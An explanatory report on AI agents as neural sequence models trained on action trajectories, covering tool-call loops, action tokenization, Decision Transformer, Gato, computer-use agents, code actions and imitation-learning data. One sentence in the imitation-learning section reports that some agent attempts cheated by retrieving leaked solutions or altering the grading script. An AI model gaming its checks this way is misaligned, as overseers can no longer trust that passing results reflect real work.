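# AI agents as sequence models trained on actions: what the term means and how agents differ from chatbots

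## Language models, actions and the loop that joins them

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by taking actions and responding to their results. Current agents edit software, operate web browsers and fill in forms, and most run on a large language model, the kind of neural network that also powers chatbots. Engineers, companies and governments define "agent" in different ways. One definition is that an agent is a neural network trained on sequences of actions, such as clicks, keystrokes and commands, in much the same way that a language model is trained on sequences of words. This definition draws on two older ideas, next-token prediction from the study of language and the agent–environment loop from reinforcement learning.

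### Predicting the next token

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program can write a whole document by repeatedly drawing a word at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the end of the text and running the model again. If the program draws "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of its words' probabilities, each given the words before it, so "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

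Real models work with tokens instead of words. Tokens are the units of the sequence that a model takes in or produces. In English text, a token is often a whole word, but it can also be part of one. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. A token can also be a piece of an image or of an action. A sequence model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. A large language model (LLM) is a large sequence model trained first on text.

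The training resembles a guessing game that goes back to the computer scientist Claude Shannon in the late 1940s. A player guesses the next word of a hidden passage, learns the right answer, and moves on to the next. An LLM does the same with an enormous body of text. After its guesses, the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that really came next more probable. Good guesses take more than grammar. Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires some arithmetic, and completing a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own* requires a fact about Virginia Woolf.

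Prediction also explains why a model can answer questions. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", "Charles" is a probable continuation because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers. "Darwin" is even more probable after "Charles". Developers strengthen the tendency to answer through instruction tuning, which is further training on hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions paired with suitable responses.

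A chat product also needs software that presents the conversation to the model as a script. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison explains that the script labels the user's and the assistant's turns and ends just after the assistant's label, so the natural continuation is the assistant's next reply. The model retains nothing between calls, so the software sends the whole conversation again every time the user writes. The resulting chatbot replies to a person, who decides what happens next.

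### The agent of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from trial and reward, used the word "agent" in its own sense long before LLMs existed. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) defines an agent in that field as just a function that takes an observation and returns an action. The environment responds to each action with another observation, and the cycle repeats.

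Sutton and Barto give the standard formal account of how an agent interacts with its environment in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and a new state. Sutton and Barto call the resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards (S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, ...) a trajectory.

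One of their examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, either high or low. With a low battery, it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its base to recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. With a low battery, for instance, the robot might recharge with probability 0.9 and wait with probability 0.1. Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward over time.

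Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, so a robot's own motors and sensors are outside the agent. The boundary between agent and environment depends on the task, and actions can range from setting motor voltages to deciding to have lunch.

Two adjustments make this vocabulary easier to use for systems that operate computers. First, a trajectory need not include rewards. It can be just the ordered record of observations and actions in one attempt at a task, which researchers also call a rollout when the model itself produced the attempt. Second, the agent's input is a history of observations and actions rather than a state. In Sutton and Barto's framework, a state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. A screenshot does not, because it omits the price on the previous page and the contents of files that are not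 open. A computer-using agent therefore receives the latest observation, meaning whatever the environment returned after the last action, together with the earlier observations and actions. This history is a sequence, which is the form of input language models take.

### From text to action

An LLM on its own can output a command but cannot run it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in its developer documentation that Claude can only respond with text when it has no tools. Engineers get around this with tool calls, which are text in a fixed format that the model outputs to request an action. The program that carries out the request is called the harness.

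In Willison's example, an instruction at the top of the prompt gives the model a format for requesting a weather report, with a function name and a city between two markers. When a user then asks about the weather in San Francisco, the probable continuation is the request `get_weather("San Francisco")`. The harness finds the request in the model's output, runs the function and adds the result, 61 degrees and partly cloudy, to the end of the sequence. It then runs the model again, and the probable continuation is now an answer that contains the temperature. Varoquaux (2025), in *AI agents that use tools*, describes this ability as an extension of answering questions by generating text, where the text is computer code.

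The same cycle can run many times before the user hears anything. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each call to the model yields either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. A message for the user ends the loop. A single request from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one and adds the latest call and its result at the end, so the whole run forms one growing sequence. (When the sequence approaches the maximum length that the model can process, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.)

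The parts of this loop line up with those of reinforcement learning. The tool call is the action and its result is the observation. The files, programs and websites that the calls reach make up the environment, and the growing sequence records the trajectory. The model fills the place of the policy. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) writes this as π(a | hₜ, I), the probability of action a given the user's instruction I and the history hₜ, where

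hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

and each o is an observation and each a an action. The step from predicting tokens to having a policy is then short. If a model writes its actions as tokens, the probability that it writes a particular action is the product of the probabilities of that action's tokens, just as the probability of "all the" was 0.44 × 0.77. A network that gives probabilities to tokens therefore gives probabilities to actions as well, and drawing tokens from it one at a time amounts to drawing an action from a policy.

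Engineers usually use "agent" to mean the whole acting system, including both the model and the program that runs it. This report uses the word the same way, except when discussing someone else's definition.

### A failing test

Suppose an online shop's software has a function that calculates discounted prices. For a price of 200 and a discount of 10 percent, it should return 180, but it returns 190 because the code subtracts 10 instead of 10 percent of the price. Programmers catch such mistakes with tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the right answer. The test for this function fails.

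A user who takes the problem to a chatbot pastes in the function and asks how to fix it. The chatbot replies once, explaining that the function treats a percentage as an amount of money and offering a corrected line, `price * (1 - percent / 100)`. The user then opens the file, puts in the new line, saves it and runs the test. If the test still fails, the user has to come back with the new error message.

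With a coding agent, the user writes only "Fix the failing discount test". A typical run looks like this:

| Step | Action (the model writes it, the harness carries it out) | Observation (the harness adds it to the sequence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the file `discount.py` | The code, including the line `price - percent` |
| 2 | Run the test | An error: expected 180, got 190 |
| 3 | Edit the file, putting in `price * (1 - percent / 100)` | Confirmation of the change |
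| 4 | Run the test again | The test passes |
| 5 | Stop, with a message to the user that describes the fix | None; the loop ends |

The agent also reads the error, but this doesn't require a separate action. The harness adds the error message to the sequence after step 2, and the model's next output depends on it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, lists reading the error as a separate step, so its outline of such a repair has six steps.

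The harness doesn't specify that an edit comes after a failed test. If step 2 had returned a message that the test file did not exist, the agent would probably have searched for the file next. But the harness can partly control when the run ends. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a similar repair in which the agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, and then reports success. If a programmer had capped that run at two rounds of tool calls, it would have stopped before the edit.

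The chatbot and the agent write the same corrected line of code. The chatbot displays the line for a person to use or ignore, while the agent puts it in the file, and the result of the next test is added to the sequence that the model continues.

### The definition

The definition under examination is this: **an agent is a neural sequence model trained on sequences of actions.**

"Sequences of actions" must mean trajectories, which include observations as well as actions, because a network could predict little about the next click from a list of earlier clicks without the screens they landed on. With the screens included, training can work as it does for text. The network assigns probabilities to what comes next in the record, and the training procedure raises the probability of the action that came next. A sequence model whose training included trajectories can be called an "action-trained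 model" for short.

Some existing systems match this description closely. Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Fara-7B*, present a small Microsoft model that operates a web browser. They began with an existing model that processes both images and text, and trained it further on data that included 145,603 recorded attempts at web tasks, about a million steps in all. A trajectory in their notation starts with the user's request q₀, followed by steps that each contain an observation oₜ, a stretch of written reasoning rₜ and an action aₜ. The model learned to predict the reasoning and the action from everything before them:

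P(rₜ, aₜ | q₀, o₀, r₀, a₀, …, oₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The model can take eleven actions, including clicking a given point on the screen, typing, scrolling, visiting a web address and ending the task. *OpenCUA* (2025), a project that collects recordings of people using desktop computers, likewise models an agent's decisions as predictions of the next action from the instruction and the earlier states and actions.

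The definition claims that an agent is a model, rather than a model plus the software around it, and that the agent's ability came from training on actions. *Agents*, a set of lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University (Welleck, 2025), takes a similar position on the first claim: "An agent is simply a policy!" However, a system can act without the training that the definition requires. A model that had learned only from ordinary text might still write a usable tool call if the prompt explained the format, as in the weather example, and a harness could carry it out. Conversely, an action-trained model does nothing without a harness, even though it has had the training.

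Both claims are disputed. On the first, Hugging Face says that a policy is not an agent, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines its subject as an LLM plus a harness. On the second, Willison describes a coding agent as an LLM, a set of instructions and tools in a loop, and does not require the LLM to have been trained on actions.

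## How actions are written down as sequences

For a network to learn from trajectories the way a language model learns from text, the actions in them must be represented as tokens. Developers can then reuse the network and training objective used for text almost unchanged. They still have to choose how to turn an action, such as a click or a motor command, into tokens, and which tokens in the trajectory the model should learn to predict.

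### The policy and the loss mask

The model's next-token predictions determine a policy p(a | h), the probability of an action a given the history h. Training improves these predictions by reducing the loss, which for a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p falls.

A trajectory also contains tokens that the model never has to write, because the harness supplies the error messages and screenshots during a run. Developers therefore use a loss mask, m, which is 1 for the tokens that the model should learn to predict and 0 for all others. For a trajectory of tokens s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the mean loss is

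Loss = −[Σᵢ mᵢ ln p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)] / Σᵢ mᵢ

Take the agent that repaired the discount function. Suppose it ran the test with the command `pytest test_discount.py`, and suppose this command splits into three tokens:

| Part of the trajectory | Written by | Mask | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fix the failing discount test" | User | 0 | – | 0 |
| `pytest` | Agent | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
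| ` test_discount` | Agent | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| `.py` | Agent | 1 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| "expected 180, got 190" | Environment | 0 | – | 0 |

The three losses add up to about 1.02, so the mean loss is about 0.34. Most of the loss comes from predicting the name of the test file, and training will change that prediction most. The observation tokens add nothing to the loss, though they stay in the history as input.

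Without the mask, most of the loss could come from observations rather than actions. If the error message had seven tokens and the model gave each a probability of 0.1, the mean loss over all ten tokens would be about 1.71. The message would account for 94 percent of that loss, so training would mostly teach the model to predict error messages.

In practice, the mask often keeps more than actions in the training loss. Fara-7B, the small browser-operating model described earlier, learned to predict its written reasoning as well as its clicks. A strict reading of "trained on sequences of actions" would exclude that reasoning, though in such models it comes just before the action and affects the action's probability.

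### Decision Transformer: asking for a score

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, tested whether this kind of training could replace the usual algorithms of reinforcement learning. They took the transformer, the network design behind GPT and most other language models, and trained it on recorded trajectories in the order

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here s is a state, a is an action and R̂ is the return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end. In a game that gives 1 point early on and 2 points later, the return-to-go is 3 at the start and 2 after the first point. Each item took one place in the sequence, and a small layer of the network converted it directly into a list of numbers, without using tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The loss covered only the actions. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting the states and returns, but this didn't improve performance.

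The return-to-go makes it possible to learn from a mixture of good and bad play. The network learns which actions go with high totals and which go with low ones. To run it, a person sets the first R̂ to the desired score, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. (This can mislead when the high scores in the records came from luck.)

The main test used four Atari video games and 500,000 recorded moves, 1 percent of the experience that another program had gathered while learning to play. The strongest rival was Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates future reward and deliberately keeps its estimates low. Chen and colleagues also trained the same network without the return-to-go, which is plain imitation. In their scores, 0 is random play and 100 is a professional player:

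| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The win on Breakout is less certain than it looks, since the score varied by 97.5 either side of the mean over three training runs. The loss on Qbert is large, and plain imitation did about as well as the new method there. Still, a method taken almost unchanged from language modelling came close to or beat a specialised algorithm on three games out of four. The long history helped a great deal. When the network was given only the current step instead of the last 30 to 50, its score fell to 73.9 on Breakout and 2.5 on Pong.

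A toy problem shows how such a network can do better than the records it learned from. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 random walks of ten steps each on a network of 20 points joined by one-way links. Each step earned a reward of −1 until the walk reached a goal, so a high return meant a short path. They trained the transformer on these walks, then had it generate both returns and actions, with an extra weighting in favour of high returns. Its paths were nearly as short as possible. Some had appeared within a recorded walk, but 15.8 percent were new and combined pieces of different walks. Chen and colleagues used the extra weighting only in this example, so it doesn't explain the Atari scores.

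Chen and colleagues tested whether the network was only imitating the best part of its data by training a plain imitator on just the highest-scoring records. On simulated walking and reaching tasks, where data was plentiful, imitating the best 10 percent gave an average score of 56.7, against 56.1 for Decision Transformer and 39.5 for imitating everything. Specifying a desired return therefore had little advantage over filtering the data on those tasks. With the small Atari dataset, however, imitating the best 10 percent scored only 28.5 on Breakout and 2.5 on Pong, far below Decision Transformer. Filtering discards bad games, which still contain useful information about how a game works. It also requires a cut-off, and the only way to find the best one is to try several in the environment.

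### Gato: one sequence for text, games and robots

Decision Transformer used a separate network for each task. A year later, Reed, Żołna and colleagues at DeepMind trained one network, Gato, on 604 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, a real robot arm, image captioning and conversation (*A Generalist Agent*, 2022). They dropped the return-to-go and instead filtered the training data, keeping episodes that scored at least 80 percent of what an expert program achieved.

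To mix such different material, Reed and colleagues turned everything into one flat sequence:

| Material | How Gato represents it | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 32,000 | 0 to 31,999 |
| Images | Squares of 16 × 16 pixels, row by row | None (each square becomes a list of numbers) |
| Button presses | Whole numbers | 0 to 1,023 |
| Joint positions and torques | Values scaled to between −1 and 1, then sorted into 1,024 equal bins | 32,000 to 33,023 |

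A torque is a turning force, here one that a motor applies to a joint. A torque with a scaled value of 0.5 falls into bin 768, counting from 0, and becomes token 32,768. Each bin is about 0.002 wide, so the rounding loses little. The numbers for buttons overlap with those for text, so token 5 can be either a button or a piece of a word, depending on its position in the sequence.

Each step in a task is written as observation tokens, a separator and then action tokens. The training loss covers only text and recorded actions, with images and other non-text observations masked out. To use Gato, a program first gives it part of a successful demonstration to show it which task to do. Gato then writes one action token at a time until the command is complete. The program turns the tokens back into button presses or torques and carries them out.

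Gato achieved more than half the expert's score on over 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. On a real robot arm, it stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes about as reliably as a system built for that task alone. Its conversation was weaker, and Reed and colleagues describe its replies as often superficial or factually incorrect.

These results show that one network can learn many kinds of action, but it is less clear whether learning one kind helps with another. A network of the same design and size, trained only on Atari, reached the average human score on 44 games, almost twice as many as Gato. Reed and colleagues think a larger Gato could close the gap, but they kept it to 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a robot in real time.

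They also held back four tasks, trained smaller versions of Gato on different mixtures of data, and gave each version a few demonstrations of the new tasks. Pre-training on everything worked best for balancing a pole and for a robot assembly task. Pre-training on text and images alone didn't help with the pole and made the assembly task harder to learn. In a boxing game, a network with no pre-training did best. One network can learn both text and torques when they are put into the same sequence, but this doesn't make knowledge of one useful for the other.

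### Keyboard, mouse and command line

Gato needed special tokens for torques because its text vocabulary had no convenient way to represent them. Agents that operate computers can usually do without special tokens, because a click or a command is easy to write as text using the model's existing vocabulary.

Qwen-CUA, released in August 2026 by the developers of the Qwen language models and the research group XLANG Lab, is a recent example. Its only observations are screenshots, and it has a short list of possible actions, as Shuai Bai, Tianyi Bai and colleagues (2026) set out in *Qwen-CUA*:

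| Kind | Actions |
|---|---|
| Keyboard | Press a key or a combination; hold or release a key; type text |
| Mouse | Move; click left, right or middle; double-click or triple-click; drag; hold or release the left button; scroll up and down or sideways |
| Control | Ask for a new screenshot; wait; end the task as a success or a failure; ask the user for information or confirmation |

One control action ends the run, and another hands the next move to a person. Control actions don't operate any software, but the model still chooses them by writing tokens, so its policy covers when to stop and when to ask as well as where to click.

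The model writes some reasoning, then outputs each action as a tool call. During reinforcement learning, the loss includes the tokens of both, and a mask excludes the task instructions, screenshots and user messages. Once a run has more than 20 screenshots in context, the harness replaces the oldest ten with a short placeholder but keeps the reasoning and actions from those steps. The history h in p(a | h) is therefore the sequence as edited by the harness, which may omit some of what happened.

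With this small vocabulary, Qwen-CUA scored 86.2 on OSWorld-Verified, a set of 360 everyday tasks in desktop and web applications, compared with 83.4 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7 for GPT-5.5. On OSWorld 2.0, which has much longer tasks, it completed 18.5 percent, compared with 20.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. It took an average of 219 turns per task, more than twice as many as either of the other two models, partly because it makes only one keyboard or mouse action per turn while they can send several at once.

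A command line lets an agent do more with each action. Renaming a thousand files by mouse takes thousands of actions, but a single line of text in a shell, the program that runs typed commands, can do it. Bai and colleagues gave Qwen-CUA access to Bash, a common shell, and tested it on tasks involving a simulated person's files and accounts. The average number of turns fell from 63.6 to 49.1, but the score also fell, from 58.7 to 55.1. The score of Qwen3.7, an earlier model without the same specialised training, fell further, from 51.6 to 41.8. These results show that a larger set of actions can make an agent worse. Bai and colleagues suspect that the models haven't learned when to switch between the screen and the shell. They expect more training to fix this, but haven't yet tested that.

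### Code as one action

An action can also be a whole program. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a user asks for the five customers who brought in the most revenue last quarter, and Claude responds with code that calls a tool to look up purchases. The code can then add up the purchases, sort the customers and print five names. If the model called the tool directly, every purchase record would enter the sequence, and the model would have to do the sums itself. According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, tool descriptions and results have sometimes filled more than 50,000 tokens before the agent reads a request.

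*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for writing actions as Python programs. It compared them with actions written as plain text or as JSON, a structured data format that many tool calls use. On 82 tasks that required several tools, the best model, a version of GPT-4, succeeded 74.4 percent of the time with Python, 53.7 percent with text and 52.4 percent with JSON. It also needed about two fewer turns with Python.

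One explanation is that Python has loops and variables, so one action can replace several. Another is that ordinary training data for language models contains much more code than text in any particular JSON format. Wang and colleagues tried to isolate the second effect with tasks that needed only one tool call, where loops don't help. Python still did as well as or better than the alternatives for most models, though the differences were often small. The second explanation matters for the definition of an agent because it means a model can learn part of how to act from text that records no actions.

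The advantage of code over JSON depends on the model. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, compared the two on 14 models. One example task was to find the circumference of a circle and the area of a square. With JSON the model makes two calls, while with code it writes one shell command containing a short script that makes both. Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with code. GPT-5.6-Terra rose from 73.5 to 84.1 percent, but GPT-4o dropped from 81.9 to 55.0 percent, largely because its scripts crashed when it wrote the symbol for a line break instead of an actual line break. The functions in this test only recorded how the model called them, so the results measure how well models write calls and provide little evidence of how well they respond to what functions return.

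Other tests did return real results. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) gave three models tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Writing actions as code cut token use by 70 to 90 percent. It also raised the success rate by 13 percentage points for a Qwen model and 19 for a Nemotron model, but the gain for a Gemma model was too small to distinguish from chance. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) used language models to simulate apps. In that test, 26 percent of the discarded attempts with JSON calls had run out of steps, compared with almost none of those with Python.

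Code can also control robots. Si, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, had GPT-6 Astra do 700 simulated robot tasks, either by calling one movement or camera function at a time or by writing short programs that combined the same functions. Writing programs raised the success rate from 63.1 to 71.7 percent. On tasks that both versions solved, it also cut the number of calls to the model from 17.0 to 8.7. In one case, a single program worked out where to put down a bowl, lowered the arm, let go, and requested a picture only if the task was still unfinished. Calling one function at a time took four separate calls to do this.

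The drawback of bundling steps is that the model has to write the whole program before it sees any of the results, so the program's own checks have to handle anything unexpected between calls. Code also doesn't replace perception or human goals, as Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of the field. In the robot tests, many of the functions that the programs called were neural networks trained to move the arm.

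A click and a hundred-line program are both sequences of tokens, but the program's is much longer. If a model gives each token of a 100-token program a probability of 0.98, the whole program has a probability of about 0.13, although many differently written programs might work equally well. The agent's designer chooses what counts as one action, so two agents with the same model can take very different numbers of steps to do the same task.

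### How far one vocabulary reaches

If keyboard and mouse actions can operate almost any software, they can also operate anything that software controls. Aggarwal and Welleck tested this idea in November 2026, in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, on tasks that normally need specialised systems. They built four programs that show a 3D scene or a video and provide buttons for moving around or selecting objects. They had an ordinary computer-use agent, running on Google's Gemini Flash models, operate these programs in four competitions at a computer vision conference, changing only the software between competitions.

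| Competition | Task | Place | Agent's score | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSUN3D | Mark the part of a 3D scene to use, such as a drawer handle | 1st | 25.9 | 21.5 |
| MeViSv2-Text | Mark the objects in a video that fit a description | 2nd | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| DialNav | Find a place by asking a guide for directions | 3rd | 65.3 | Not reported |
| VLNVerse | Find a place from written directions | 6th | 87.3 | 90.7 |

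The agent used the keyboard and mouse to direct other models that did part of this work. In the two marking tasks, it clicked on an object, and specialised vision models inside the software traced the object's outline. In DialNav, another model played the guide. The scenes also stayed still while the agent decided what to do next, whereas the physical world keeps changing.

To test whether it mattered that the actions were clicks, Aggarwal and Welleck reran the agent on a sample of tasks with text commands that triggered the same operations. Scores differed by at most four points, and clicking scored higher in two of the four competitions. At least for these tasks, the form of the action mattered little once the right operations were available.

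Robot movements are harder to write as sequences because they are continuous. Most systems that control robots with a language model add a separate component to produce the movements. Aggarwal and Welleck point out that clicking on a screen also seemed to need extra help at first. A screen of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million possible targets. Early agents relied on numbered labels or a second model to find the right one, but current models write the coordinates as text.

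To test whether the same approach could work for motion, the researchers trained a standard model with 9 billion parameters on 1,000 demonstrations of two tasks with a pair of simulated robot arms. The model wrote every movement as plain text, without Gato's special tokens. It succeeded in 56 percent of attempts, compared with 59 percent for π0.5, a model designed for robots and trained on the same demonstrations.

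The main obstacle is speed. The 9-billion-parameter model took about 0.4 seconds to write an action. That was fast enough here because a new camera image arrived only once a second and one action could cover a longer stretch of movement. Gato's block-stacking arm needed a new command 20 times a second. A humanoid robot has many more motors than two arms, and writing a number for each would take even longer. Aggarwal and Welleck expect such robots to need a more compact way of writing actions, and possibly a new set of tokens.

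## Learning to act from recorded actions

The browser-operating model Fara-7B and the multi-purpose network Gato both learned to act through imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce the actions in recorded attempts at tasks, called trajectories. The training is ordinary next-token prediction. Getting good recordings is harder, and much recent research is about how to get them and how much they help.

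### From a recording to a policy

In imitation learning, a person or program attempts tasks while software logs each observation and action. Developers throw out the bad attempts and train the model to predict the actions in the rest, usually leaving the observations out of the loss.

The trained model copies the whole mix of behaviour in its data. Suppose developers have 100 recorded attempts at repairs like that of the discount function, of which 70 begin by reading the code and 30 by running the test. If the model gives reading first a probability p, its average loss on the opening move is

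−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p is 0.7. A perfect imitator therefore starts by reading the code 70 percent of the time, whether or not reading first works better.

Filtering out failed attempts changes how often the imitator takes each action. Suppose 60 percent of the 70 attempts that began with reading succeeded, and 90 percent of the 30 that began with running the test. If the developers keep only the successes, they have 42 attempts that began with reading and 27 that began with the test, so the imitator will run the test first 39 percent of the time instead of 30. Discarding failures moves the policy towards actions that work, even though nobody labelled individual actions as good or bad. But wasted or mistaken steps in successful attempts stay in the data.

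Success can also be hard to establish. *Let It Flow* (2025), the report on Alibaba's agent model ROME, warns that many expert demonstrations pass every test but still contain logical errors. ROME's developers applied four filters in sequence: simple rules rejected malformed tool calls, a language model judged whether each attempt addressed the problem, a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) checked that the solution worked, and human experts inspected a sample of the rest. In *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which presents an open model for command-line work, the developers also excluded attempts in which the agent cheated by retrieving a leaked solution or altering the script that graded it, since a model trained on these would learn to do the same.

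Failed attempts can be useful training data because a model that imitates only attempts that went smoothly sees few examples of recovering from a mistake. This problem grows over long tasks, as errors compound. In *Youtu-LLM*, Lu, Qin and colleagues (2025) used failed attempts to train a small Tencent model with about 2 billion parameters. For research questions, they kept the failed attempts and added an explanation of what went wrong. For coding tasks, they cut the failed attempts off at the first edit or test and had a model write a different action from that point.

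Developers can check how well the imitation is going without running the agent at all. *IQuest-Q1* does this with recordings held back from training, using a measure called bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ P / (length of the text in bytes)

P is the probability that the model gives to the recorded text. In the earlier example, a model gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 to the three tokens of `pytest test_discount.py`. P is their product, 0.36, or 1.47 bits. The command is 23 bytes long, so the score is 0.064 bits per byte. If training raises the middle probability to 0.9, the score falls to 0.027. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text differently.

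The measure is most useful early in training, when a model can't yet finish whole tasks. But it penalizes good actions that differ from the recorded ones, so IQuest-Q1's developers combine it with separate tests of individual skills.

### The shortage of recordings

The web holds an enormous amount of text about tasks, such as manuals, forum answers and finished programs, but few records of people doing them. A manual might include the instruction to open the settings menu, while a trajectory would also contain the screen before the click, the position of the click and the menu that appeared. A finished program doesn't include the commands its author ran, the error messages or the abandoned attempts.

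Programming is a partial exception because public code repositories keep a history of changes. ROME's developers selected about a million repositories and paired reviewers' comments with the code changes that followed. Each pair loosely resembles an observation and an action, but omits everything the programmer did between reading the comment and finishing the change. *Let It Flow* still describes open-source material as too sparse and noisy for training agents, and *IQuest-Q1* reports that suitable trajectories are scarce and come from a limited set of tasks.

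One way to get recorded actions is to pay people for demonstrations. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI had people answer questions using a text-only web browser and recorded their commands, such as searching, following links and quoting passages. About 6,000 demonstrations were enough to teach GPT-3, a model trained on text, to use the browser. The best version also wrote 64 answers to each question, and a second model trained on human preferences picked one. Human judges preferred the chosen answers to the demonstrators' own 56 percent of the time.

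For *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (2022), Humphreys and colleagues at DeepMind collected 2.4 million demonstrations from 77 people on 104 small web tasks, such as filling in a form with keyboard and mouse. Their agent, trained with a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning, matched average human performance on these tasks. The demonstrations took about 6,300 hours in total, or less than ten seconds each. In the same time, people could record fewer than 800 tasks that each take a full working day, so this approach becomes very expensive as tasks get longer.

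A second answer is to infer the actions from video. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with the game Minecraft in *Video PreTraining* (2022). Contractors played for about 2,000 hours while software recorded the screen, keyboard and mouse. The researchers trained a network on these recordings to look at the frames before and after an action and work out which keys the player pressed. This is much easier than predicting a player's next move, because the later frames show the result. If the inventory opens, for example, the player probably pressed the key that opens it.

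The network then labelled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web, and a second network learned to imitate the labelled play from past frames alone. The second network could chop down trees and craft a table from the wood. A modest amount of paid recording made a much larger amount of free video usable, but this only works when actions have visible effects on screen.

Agents can also gather recordings while in use. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Agents for Computer Use* that such agents can learn from watching people operate the devices the agents run on. But most of the large recent collections come from a third source, other models.

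### Trajectories written by stronger models

A capable model can attempt thousands of tasks at once, and every attempt leaves a complete record. The model needs tasks, environments to do them in and a way to check the results. ROME's developers packaged each programming task as an instruction, a recipe for building the same computer environment every time, and a set of tests. *IQuest-Q1* describes more than a million such packages made from code repositories. Its developers ran an agent on each one and kept the valid, complete attempts.

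ROME's training shows how much of this material developers now use. The model first learned from about 500 billion tokens of coding and reasoning tasks. It then learned from about 300 billion tokens of trajectories that stronger models, including Claude and a 480-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, generated in sandboxes such as file systems and simulated online shops. After further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it solved 57.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, and 24.7 percent of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. These scores reflect the whole training process, so they don't show how much the trajectories contributed.

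Running tools at this scale is expensive, partly because search engines charge for each query. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, avoided this expense when they trained AgentFounder, a model for answering hard questions by searching the web. They had a language model write questions from collected facts, then write a plan and a first tool call for each question, but they didn't run the calls. Another model judged whether each plan would probably find the facts the question was based on.

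Before this check, half the plans were sound. The check removed 43.5 percent of all plans and raised the share of sound ones among the rest to 82 percent. Out of 1,000 plans, it kept 565, of which about 463 were sound and about 102 were not. It removed only about 37 of the 500 sound plans.

Su and colleagues also reworked real trajectories, including failed ones. At each step, a language model added alternatives to the recorded action. The training text lists all these actions in random order, followed by the one the agent took and its actual result, and ends with whether the attempt succeeded. The model being trained therefore learns from a series of choices rather than a single path. Lu and colleagues worked backwards from finished academic papers and court decisions, constructing searches that led to the sources those documents cite.

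Much of this data records actions only in a loose sense. Of the 200 billion tokens that Lu and colleagues call trajectories, 45 billion are worked reasoning and mathematics, which include plans and self-checks but no responses from an outside environment. Experiments on the effect of "agent data" often measure the effect of this sort of material too.

Synthetic recordings can also be too uniform. In one long task, IQuest-Q1 made 35 tool-call errors by getting the names of tools and their parameters wrong. An agent built on the model itself examined 6,054 tool calls and found that most of the training data used a single tool-call format. What the model learned from that format didn't carry over reliably to others. The agent proposed cleaning the data and adding more formats, and human experts approved the plan.

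### How much the extra training adds

Developers usually give a model this data in mid-training, a stage of next-token training between general pre-training and the final tuning. To measure the effect of mid-training, they can mid-train one of two copies of a model and then fine-tune both in the same way.

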